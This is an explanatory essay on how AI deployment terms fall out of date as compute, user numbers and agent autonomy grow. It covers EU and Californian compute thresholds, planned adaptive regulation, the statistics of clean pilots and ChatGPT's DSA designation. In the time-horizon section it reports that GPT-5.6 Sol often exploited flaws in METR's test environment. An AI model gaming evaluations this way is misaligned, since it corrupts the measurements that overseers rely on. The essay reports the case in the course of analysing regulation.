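# Keeping the terms of an AI deployment up to date as compute, users and autonomy grow

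## What a deployment arrangement contains and why growth can outrun it

An AI system's deployment arrangement is the whole set of terms under which people use it. These terms include laws, the developer's published promises, contract clauses, and software settings that limit what the system can access. Whoever writes them has a particular system in mind and makes assumptions about how much computation it uses, how many people rely on it, and how much it does without asking anyone. All three tend to grow, but the terms stay the same until someone changes them.

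### The four layers

Legislatures write the laws that bind AI developers and often the organisations that use their systems. Regulators fill in the details where a statute lets them. Many duties apply only above a numerical threshold. EU law sets one at 10^25 arithmetic operations used in training and another at 45 million monthly users. Amending a statute can take years, although a legislature can give a regulator the power to adjust particular numbers.

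A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and which safeguards those capabilities require. It binds only the developer, which can rewrite it within any limits set by law. A hospital that uses the model has no say in those changes, even if its own safety case relies on the framework.

Contracts and licences bind the supplier and the customer who agree to them. Neither can change the terms alone unless the contract allows it, as standard consumer terms often do for the supplier.

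The last layer concerns agents, which are AI systems that can produce text and also use tools to take actions, such as sending an email or changing a calendar. An agent's permissions determine which tools and accounts it can use and which steps need a person's approval. A user or an administrator grants these permissions within the options the developer offers, and can change them in seconds. The software blocks any action the permissions don't allow.

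The layers therefore change at very different speeds. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced dots, personal agents that run continuously and act without a prompt. By December, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), dots could sign in to websites with a user's stored passwords and pay for purchases, with the user confirming each payment. Dots are on by default in ChatGPT's Enterprise workspaces. A company that wrote its internal rules when ChatGPT only answered questions may now have agents in its workspace under those rules.

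### Compute, users and autonomy

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Inference compute is what the trained model uses each time it answers or acts. The two can grow separately. An operator can let an existing model work longer on each request, or run many copies of it, without further training. Rule-makers use training compute as a proxy for risk, which is harder to measure.

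A user count needs a stated period. Weekly users are the different people who use a service within a week, and monthly users are those who use it within a month, so a month's count is at least as high as the count for any week in that month. Neither count measures how much each person uses the service.

Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person directing or approving it. It is distinct from capability: a simple script that cancels appointments on its own has more autonomy than a highly capable model that only drafts letters.

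### An example: the appointment assistant

Suppose a health authority pilots an assistant that drafts replies to patients' messages about appointments. It handles 100 sessions a day for 100 days, 10,000 in all. The authority agrees to the following terms, each reasonable for a pilot of that size.

| Term of the pilot | Layer | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| The authority's lawyers classify the assistant as a drafting aid, outside the rules for systems that make decisions about patients | Law | A member of staff makes every decision |
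| The authority relies on the tests that the developer ran before releasing the model | Developer's framework | The model, and the inference compute it uses per reply, stay close to what the developer tested |
| The supplier's liability stops at one year's fee | Contract | Mistakes are few and cheap to put right |
| The authority suspends the assistant after ten wrong drafts in a week | Contract | A week holds about 700 sessions |
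| The authority evaluates the assistant on day 100 | Contract | The pilot ends on day 100 |
| The assistant can read the appointment calendar but cannot write to it | Permissions | Nothing takes effect until a person acts |
| A clerk approves every draft before it goes out | Permissions | One clerk can get through 100 drafts in a day |

Two years later the assistant handles 1 million sessions a day, a hundred times as many as in the whole pilot, and it books and cancels by itself. Somebody must have granted it the write access it needs to book, but nobody has rewritten the rest of the arrangement.

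### How fast the three dimensions are growing

The assistant's ten-thousandfold growth is invented, but real growth has also been steep. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists the weekly user figures OpenAI has announced for ChatGPT: 100 million in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion by the autumn of 2026. That is a twelvefold rise in under three years. Comparisons across announcements need care, because OpenAI gave a monthly figure of 1 billion in June 2026 and then went back to weekly ones. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* also points out that the figures count people, not what they do. Once a user has an agent that runs all day, the number of actions can multiply without any increase in the number of users.

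METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying AI development at Anthropic. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check this. If the finding holds, a term pegged to training compute can fall behind the models' capabilities even when compute grows at its old pace.

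Inference compute shows up in spending. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) values the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of coding agents in October 2026 at $2,400 at list prices, up 62% from the previous month. The figure illustrates how quickly one person's use can grow, though researchers at an AI company are not typical users.

Autonomy has no agreed unit. The most commonly quoted substitute is METR's time horizon, the task length, measured in skilled-human time, at which an agent's predicted chance of success is 50%. To estimate it, METR gives agents a large set of tasks, times skilled humans on most of the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human's time. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In November 2026, METR published a new edition with longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026,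 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relying on a report in The Information, puts recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week, with the horizon doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

That number has several limitations. The horizon expresses how difficult a task is, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that it is not how long an agent can act autonomously. The tasks in the edition before November were self-contained, came mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and had answers that a program could check; METR called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated by exploiting flaws in the test environment so often that its horizon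 depended heavily on how the evaluators scored those attempts. The November edition added more open-ended work, on which the models did worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations the models designed for them were useful.

A health authority would care little about a 50% success rate, because even a system that fails once in a hundred sessions produces one failure a day in the pilot and 10,000 a day two years later. But a 99% horizon cannot yet be measured. METR (2026) estimated that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far less than 1% of them faulty.

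Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents do in real work, and that the gap is widening. He relies largely on OpenAI's internal data, which do show uneven progress. Between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four human hours rose from 23% to 46%, but in October it was 79% for monitoring training runs and only 25% for writing code to serve models. Naam's argument is a good reason not to set review dates by extrapolating METR's curve, but it doesn't justify leaving terms alone, since success on those tasks still doubled in seven months.

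### Three ways terms stop fitting

Growth can break a term in different places, and the repair depends on which part has failed.

Sometimes a number in the arrangement no longer tracks the risk. The pilot's suspension rule allowed ten wrong drafts a week, about one in 70 sessions. At 7 million sessions a week, ten errors is one in 700,000, so the rule would be too strict and would suspend an assistant far more accurate than the one the authority first approved. A training-compute threshold can instead become too lax, because developers now also gain capability from further training after the main run and from more inference compute. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, concludes that rules tied to a single upstream variable such as training scale are likely to be incomplete. The paper synthesises other reports and does no tests of its own, but METR's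 finding at Anthropic supports the same conclusion.

Regulators faced this problem long before AI. The United States first measured airborne particles by their total quantity, with visible black smoke in mind. Studies later linked the harm to health mainly to smaller particles, which even a stricter limit on the total would not have targeted. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore moved the standard to particles under 10 micrometres, and later to those under 2.5.

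In other cases the category no longer describes the system. The authority's lawyers classified a drafting aid, but the system now cancels patients' appointments without anyone checking. The underlying model may be the same, but giving it write access was enough to make the classification out of date. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that fixed risk categories fail in this way because organisations keep repurposing and recombining AI systems, so a model that is low-risk in isolation becomes high-risk inside a larger chain of decisions. Paz adds that companies can split or relabel a high-risk system to escape its category. He reasons from the theory of complex systems and doesn't count how often either happens. His wider conclusion, that risk classification is the wrong foundation altogether, goes further than his argument supports, because the authority's lawyers could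 have caught the change by asking one question when somebody granted write access.

Some safeguards stop working at the new volume. Suppose a clerk must approve every draft and needs two minutes for each. Reviewing the pilot's drafts takes three hours and twenty minutes a day. Reviewing a million drafts a day would take more than 33,000 hours, or over 4,000 clerks working eight-hour days. If an authority kept the rule on paper, its clerks would click "approve" without reading.

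Test results from a pilot can also become inadequate as use grows. Suppose the pilot's 10,000 sessions produced no serious errors. By a standard statistical rule, the authority could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 3 in 10,000. At a million sessions a day, that rate would mean 300 serious errors daily, even on the generous assumption that later patients resemble the early ones. Drug regulators are familiar with this problem because a clinical trial follows a fairly small and uniform group of mostly healthy adults, while a far larger and more varied population takes the drug after approval.

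### Certainty against adaptability

Revising terms whenever they stop fitting makes it hard for people to plan around them. A hospital that redesigns its staffing around an assistant needs to know that the rules will last, and a supplier cannot price a contract whose duties may change every month. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), whose *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* is the source of the particle and drug cases, ask whether it is fair to force someone to comply with a rule that may soon be softened or removed. Agencies also fear looking weak if they reverse themselves, and some officials told the researchers that their budgets barely covered writing new rules, let alone re-examining old ones.

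They also describe a drawback of permanence that is easier to overlook. Once everyone treats a decision as final, nobody has much reason to fund research into whether it was right, so its assumptions go unexamined.

Their solution is planned adaptation, which later writers also call planned adaptive regulation. It combines a prior commitment to re-evaluate an existing policy from scratch with a systematic effort to gather new facts for that re-evaluation. Both are necessary. Some agencies changed rules without collecting evidence on how those rules had worked. The US highway safety agency produced a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff could not recall anyone using the studies to adjust the rules. The appointment assistant's evaluation on day 100 would also be inadequate if it considered only whether to continue and did not reconsider the terms.

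McCray and his co-authors found 32 American initiatives for revising rules and judged that only five qualified, covering air quality, aviation safety, drug safety, and human and animal nutrition. Six of the rejected cases were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. They assembled the sample partly by asking around, so five in 32 doesn't measure how common the practice is. The sample does show that the practice can work where the stakes are high, and that a promise of review achieves little without money and someone to enforce it. The EPA repeatedly missed its five-year deadlines on air quality and began several reviews only after lawsuits. When the nutrition programmes lost their steady funding, their regular reviews became occasional.

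The air quality programme has scheduled reviews, while aviation relies on a standing body of investigators who start work whenever an aircraft crashes. All five programmes keep the people who assess the evidence separate from those who decide whether to change the rule. A regulated company can therefore know who will reopen the rule, on what occasion and with what evidence, even though it cannot know what the rule will be in ten years. This gives the company less certainty than a fixed rule would, but a fixed rule that no longer suits the circumstances also offers less certainty than it appears to.

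*Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation Conference Report* (2018), from the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), records a 2016 conference that had already applied the idea to faster technologies, including autonomous cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine. AI's timetable is different. ChatGPT's weekly users grew twelvefold in about three years, less than one five-year air quality cycle. Adaptive drug licensing, which Oye presented at the same conference in *Lessons of the Past* (2016), may be a closer model. A regulator approves a drug earlier but conditionally, limits it at first to the patients for whom the balance of benefit and risk is best, monitors them through registries and health records, and then revises the licence. On that model, the health authority could have started with the same 100 sessions a day, but it would have needed fresh evidence from each stage before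 any large increase in volume and, above all, before moving from drafting to booking.

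## Legal thresholds based on training compute

A legislature that wants stricter duties for the most powerful AI models needs a test that developers can apply before training, when nobody can yet measure what the model will do. Training compute works because developers plan and pay for it in advance. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California and New York set theirs at 10^26.

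### Estimating training compute

A language model is a large collection of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it learns from text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter: two to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameters should change. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accordingly give this approximation for large models that use all their parameters on every token:

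C ≈ 6 × P × D

The training compute of a model in FLOP, C, is approximately 6PD, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 16 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × (1.6 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 4% below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that peak they reached in practice. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, which the Commission assumes in its examples, 10,000 of these chips would finish the run in about 22 days.

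Deciding which compute to count is harder than calculating it. The Commission's general rule is that all compute contributing to a model's capabilities counts, including fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Suppose the developer has its finished model write 3 trillion tokens of text, keeps the best tenth and trains the model on that. Writing each token takes only the two prediction operations per parameter, so writing all 3 trillion takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, all of which counts even though most of the text is discarded. Training on the remaining 300 billion tokens adds 1.8 × 10^23. This brings the total to about 1.04 × 10^25, which puts the model over the threshold. If the developer published all the text, the compute used to write it would no longer count and the model would stay below the threshold. The Commission's reason for this exception is that published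 synthetic text may be indistinguishable from other public text.

Estimates also only need to be accurate to within 30%, so the true figure could be as high as 1.25 × 10^25 when the reported one is 9.6 × 10^24.

### Duties above the line

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that the model will cross it, which can be before training begins. A developer that expects to stay below the threshold must keep counting compute after the main training run, because the Commission treats everything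 the same company later does to the model as part of that model's lifecycle. Separate rules cover other companies that modify it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model, despite its training compute, is not among the most advanced. The developer carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Citing safeguards doesn't help, since a dangerous model with good safeguards still needs ongoing assessment. If the Commission accepts the argument, the developer must notify it again when the facts behind that decision change substantially.

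In the other direction, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, for which cost, time or energy use can stand in
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
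- benchmark results and capabilities, including autonomy, scalability and the tools the model can use
- reach in the EU market and the number of registered users

Under this list, a model can become subject to the stricter rules as its autonomy or use grows, even if its training compute has not changed. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons.

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a federal reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but state laws still use the higher figure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), known as SB 53, covers developers of models that take more than 10^26 operations to train, including the developer's later fine-tuning.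 These developers must all publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Those whose revenue, together with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a frontier safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute threshold and, since its amendment in 2026, the same revenue test.

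### How efficiency moves a fixed threshold

Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less training compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a model that initially took X operations to train takes only X / g^t after t years. Setting this equal to the threshold C gives X = C × g^t. After t years, a developer can therefore stay just below the threshold with a model about as capable as one that would originally have taken C × g^t operations.

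| Years after the threshold was set at 10^25 | g = 2.5 | g = 3 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 6.3 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^27 |
| 5 | 9.8 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^27 | 7.8 × 10^28 |

The EU's threshold dates from 2023, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Under any of these assumptions, a developer that stays just below that threshold in 2026 can match a model that would have required compute well above California's threshold using 2023 methods.

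Nobody knows g precisely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, which makes g about 2.5. A g of 3 would mean a doubling roughly every seven and a half months, and a g of 6 roughly every four and a half. Any single figure is also an average, since the gains arrive unevenly and help some tasks more than others.

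The nine-month estimate is older than METR's study of Anthropic, which found faster progress that training compute did not explain. If other developers have sped up in the same way, g is itself rising. The yearly factors then multiply, so a year at g = 3 followed by a year at g = 6 gives a factor of 18. Differences between estimates of g also compound, so after five years the figure for g = 6 is 32 times the figure for g = 3. Writing automatic yearly cuts into a statute would be unwise on this evidence. Still, even at the slowest of the three rates, the compute needed to match the capability of a 10^26 model falls below the EU's line in about two and a half years.

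### What training compute leaves out

Developers can also make a model more capable while adding little to its training compute count. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Yet fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of the compute of the main run, and took about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. A 1% fine-tune would bring the example model to 9.7 × 10^24, still under the threshold. If the improvement were worth a fivefold increase, the low end of the range, the model would perform like one trained with 4.8 × 10^25.

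Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should count only the compute used in the main training run, since measuring again after every fine-tune is impractical and changes the total very little. The EU and California also count later training. This has an advantage that was not apparent from the 2024 figures, because the total will reflect any shift by developers toward using a lot of compute after the main run. But a fine-tune that uses little compute will barely change the total, even if it adds a great deal of capability.

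Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, leaves a wider gap. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the small model's total includes the compute used to generate private training text for it, but not the compute used to train the large model. A company could use 5 × 10^25 operations on the original and 10^24 on a copy that keeps much of its ability, and only the original would cross the threshold.

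The legal thresholds do not count inference compute. The example model needs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it reads or writes, so after 48 trillion tokens it has used as much compute in service as it did in training. If 100 million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, it would reach that point in 48 days. The total counted toward the threshold would still be 9.6 × 10^24 operations, however long the operator lets the model work on each problem.

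Training compute is still informative in such cases. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that for any fixed amount of inference compute, the model with more training compute tends to perform better. Training compute therefore helps a regulator choose which of two models to examine. It is less useful to the health authority from the earlier example, whose supplier might keep the same model and give it a hundred times as much inference compute per appointment.

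### Why the same threshold can catch too much

In *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), the AI developer Cohere wrote that existing models were unlikely to meet the current thresholds. By April 2026, Bertuzzi was reporting that tens of models would pass the EU's threshold within months. Training runs had grown. Heim and Koessler estimate that growth at about fourfold a year, and at that rate a developer whose models use a tenth of the threshold compute would reach it in about 20 months. Chips also get cheaper, so smaller companies can afford runs that once only the largest could.

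Many of these models will be ordinary by the standards of their day, but each developer must still notify the Commission and start its risk assessments, or prepare a case for exemption that the Commission then has to read. The EU defines "high-impact capabilities" as those of the most advanced models, and the Commission accepts that this level will rise over time, so the presumption based on training compute becomes less accurate every year.

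A threshold can therefore be too low and too high at once, which Arnold and Bernardo consider entirely plausible. Suppose the largest training runs grow fourfold a year and g is 3. After two years, a legislature would have to raise a 10^25 threshold to 1.6 × 10^26 to keep covering only the largest runs, but lower it to 1.1 × 10^24 to keep covering every model above the original level of capability. The second figure is less than a hundredth of the first, so a single threshold cannot achieve both aims.

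Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the purpose of the rule. If the concern is the unknown abilities of each new generation, the threshold should rise with the compute used to train frontier models. If the concern is a particular ability, such as helping an amateur to make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as producing that ability takes less compute, unless evidence shows that the models it covers are harmless or that society has found ways to cope with them.

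### How the number can change

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" so that they reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a regulation that the legislature has empowered it to make on specified points. The procedure has four steps.

1. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, follows the technology and the market, and the Commission decides whether the threshold still fits.
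2. The Commission drafts the act and consults experts from the member states.
3. It adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit. Either can block the act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.
4. If neither objects, the act takes effect.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the act can change the compute threshold or add further thresholds, benchmarks and other indicators. The Commission could therefore raise the compute threshold to exempt ordinary models and add a capability test for unusually efficient ones.

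The Commission can make smaller adjustments more quickly by rewriting its guidelines, which it can do without asking Parliament or the Council. It did this with a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, which it uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. It changed the figure in the consultation draft after deciding that several of the models used to set it were research projects outside the law's proper scope. The same guidelines list what counts as training compute, so the Commission can in effect move the 10^25 FLOP threshold a little by changing how developers count compute towards it. However, guidelines don't bind the courts and cannot change the 10^25 figure itself.

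As of late 2026 there is no sign that the Commission has used its power over that figure. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that in July 2025 it was preparing to brief national governments on plans for an update. France and Germany wanted the threshold raised to reduce the burden on their own companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. Nine months later the Commission had still not committed itself. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the changes did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 51* page still gave 10^25 in late November 2026, although it shows the law as it stood on 27 July and might omit a later act.

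The law firm Pinsent Masons describes Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act as a statutory duty. But it requires updates only "when necessary", with no set date, and a disagreement about whether an update is necessary can go on indefinitely. The EPA missed deadlines on air quality even though they were fixed.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027, whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consult academics, companies and the open-source community, and take account of federal and international definitions. It must also consider how easily a developer can tell in advance whether the law applies to it, and whether outsiders can check. It reports its recommendations to the legislature, which must pass a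 new law to change the definitions.

Arnold and Bernardo regard updating as perhaps the most important element of an AI law. They criticised SB 1047, the Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, because it allowed almost no updating beyond an adjustment for inflation. They want predictable reviews and a body with the money and expertise to revise the terms, including between scheduled reviews. They also want a clause stating the law's purpose, to limit how far that body can go. The EU has given a capable body the power to act and a purpose to guide it, but has set no timetable for reviews. California has a firm timetable, but its department can only advise on changes.

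### Whether compute is worth keeping as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend a limited use of compute thresholds. Training compute is easy to calculate, developers know it beforehand, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing the model's design. A developer that trains with less compute to escape the rules will generally end up with a weaker model. They would therefore use compute to determine which developers must notify the regulator and test their models, and use the test results to determine which safeguards are necessary. The Institute for Law & AI takes the same position.

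Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research laboratory, doubts that the link between compute and risk is strong enough even for that. Cohere's primer, which draws on her essay on the subject, contrasts compute thresholds with the birth weight below which doctors treat a baby as at risk, a number that evidence links directly to harm. Cleaner data and better fine-tuning make an AI model more capable with little extra compute, and the risk also depends on where people use the model. Hooker expects developers to design their models to avoid the threshold.

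Some of the primer's evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares models by parameter count, which is only one factor in training compute. The primer lists small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters against Falcon with 180 billion. Among the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters took more compute than one with 3.8 billion because it trained on eleven times as much text. Cohere also develops models and has an interest in where the threshold is set. The primer's broader point about data and fine-tuning still holds, and Heim and Koessler's own figures on post-training support it.

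In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball argues that a compute threshold gives developers one more reason to cut a cost they already want to cut. American banking law sets stricter rules for larger banks, which also creates bad incentives, but banks at least generally want to grow. Ball thinks legislators face a poor choice. If they keep raising the threshold, they regulate only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities unobserved. If they leave it alone, it ends up covering much of the industry.

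The second half of that prediction has held up well for the EU's threshold. The first half depends on the largest companies continuing to test voluntarily. Ball also accepts reporting requirements at the frontier, so in practice he disagrees with Heim and Koessler less than his title suggests. They differ mainly on whether crossing the threshold should trigger heavier duties.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies to these critics that the alternatives are worse. Testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would ruin start-ups and waste effort on models that obviously have none, so regulators need some way to choose which models to test. User numbers and "demonstrated impact" track capability less closely than compute does, and nobody can measure them until after release. The article makes a similar objection to spending limits, but less convincingly, since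 it also notes that compute and cost are closely correlated. A different weakness of spending limits is that the same training run costs less as chips get cheaper, and so drops below the limit.

Transformer's case is strongest for dangers that no model yet presents, because these will probably appear first in the largest models. Transformer deliberately leaves open what should happen once models trained with less compute have the same abilities. The drift formula gives a rough estimate of how long that takes. If a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations, developers can produce it with 10^25 after about 25 months when g is 3, and after about 15 months when g is 6. During that time, a regulator that tested the first model can warn others and prepare defences. Afterwards, the compute threshold offers little protection against that ability, and regulators have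 to rely on rules based on the ability itself.

Heim and Koessler accept that other measures are better proxies for risk than training compute. One is effective compute, which adjusts training compute for gains in efficiency. Some developers use it to decide when to retest their models. A legal threshold based on effective compute would not drift as efficiency improves, but the regulator and the developer would first have to agree on how large the gains are.

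### Regulating the company instead of the model

A legislature could instead base a company's duties on its size or its total activity in AI. This would answer Ball's point about incentives, since few companies will give up revenue to avoid a safety report. It could also cover a company's distilled models and its use of inference compute without a separate calculation for each model. Arnold and Bernardo still prefer compute for now, combined with other measures. They argue that the distinctive problems of advanced models come from the models themselves, and that the companies that make them vary considerably. Revenue can also lag behind capability, since a laboratory with billions in investment and no product may have a highly capable model and almost no sales.

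California combines a compute threshold with a revenue test, and a developer must meet both before the fullest duties apply. The revenue test therefore exempts small companies from those duties even if their models exceed 10^26 operations, which partly solves the problem of covering too many developers. It does not add any developer whose models fall below that threshold, however large the company or capable the model. A law that covered everything released by a company with at least one frontier model would also cover that company's distilled models, but it would still miss an unrelated start-up that matched the same capability two years later with a tenth of the compute.

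## Terms that depend on the number of users

A fault that appears once in a million sessions will almost certainly not appear in a pilot of 10,000 sessions, but it will appear about once a day in a service that handles a million sessions a day. So a system can do more harm as its use grows, even if the system does not change. Some legislators and developers write user numbers into their terms for this reason, though others do so for commercial reasons.

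### How much a clean pilot proves

Suppose that each session in the health authority's pilot carries the same probability p of a serious error. The chance that n sessions in a row go without one is (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest value they leave open satisfies this equation:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

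Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the pilot's upper bound of 3 in 10,000, and therefore the 300 possible errors a day two years later. The true number could be zero, but the pilot was too small to show that.

By the same formula, the authority would need 3 million sessions without a serious error to be 95% confident that a service handling a million sessions a day would make no more than one serious error a day. At the pilot's pace of 100 sessions a day, collecting them would take 82 years.

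Expanding in stages is much faster. If the authority will accept up to three serious errors a day, n clean sessions (sessions without a serious error) justify a volume of n sessions a day. The pilot's 10,000 clean sessions therefore justify 10,000 a day. Nine clean days at that volume bring the total to 100,000 sessions, and nine more at 100,000 a day bring it to a million. An error slows the expansion because it raises the upper bound on the error rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

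That schedule of 18 days depends on assumptions that a real service may not meet. The rule assumes that sessions are independent. If 400 patients accounted for all 10,000 pilot sessions, and errors depended mainly on who was writing, the evidence would be closer to 400 tests than to 10,000, and the upper bound would be 0.75%. The rule also assumes that later patients resemble the early ones, that the supplier doesn't change the model, and that someone notices every error. A wrongly cancelled appointment might go unnoticed for months. Finally, 10,000 drafts without errors don't show how well the assistant books appointments.

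### Small shares of a large number

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published by OpenAI in October 2025, estimates what share of ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users. The last column below applies the same shares to the 1.2 billion it had by autumn 2026.

| Sign in a user's conversations that week | Share of weekly users | People at 800 million | People at 1.2 billion |
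|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The groups may overlap, so adding them up could overstate the total. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and the shares may have changed since. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since any population of 800 million includes many people in crisis. But a trial with 1,000 users would include only one or two people a week who showed signs of suicidal planning, and its organisers might treat them as isolated cases.

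OpenAI also reported that an updated model gave the response OpenAI wanted in 91% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. The failure rate in ordinary use is probably lower than 9%, because OpenAI chose difficult cases for the test. But even at 1%, with one such conversation per person, 12,000 of the 1.2 million people would get a poor response each week. Sending every such conversation to a human reviewer would also produce far more alerts than any pilot has to handle.

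For the gravest errors, the authority would need both a maximum rate and a maximum number. The pilot's suspension rule, ten wrong drafts in a week, was a fixed count, so it became too strict as use grew. A limit set only as a percentage allows more people to come to harm as use grows.

### ChatGPT crosses the EU's threshold

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022, places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. That is about a tenth of the population, and Article 33 requires the European Commission to adjust the number if the population changes by 5% or more. The compute thresholds have no such built-in correction. The extra duties begin only after the Commission designates a service, which then has four months to comply.

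OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT in October 2024 and publishes the number of people in the EU who use it every six months.

| Six-month period | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| To autumn 2024 | 11.2 million | 0.2 |
| To March 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.9 |
| To September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 |
| To March 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 |
| To September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 |

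The two earliest figures come from Search Engine Land and the latest from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page. When OpenAI reported 120.4 million users in October 2025, the Commission confirmed that it was considering designation. *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (Stieffatre) reported that in February 2026 the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission aimed to finish in the first quarter. It missed that target. *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that the Commission was still deciding after OpenAI published the figure of 159.1 million on 27 April.

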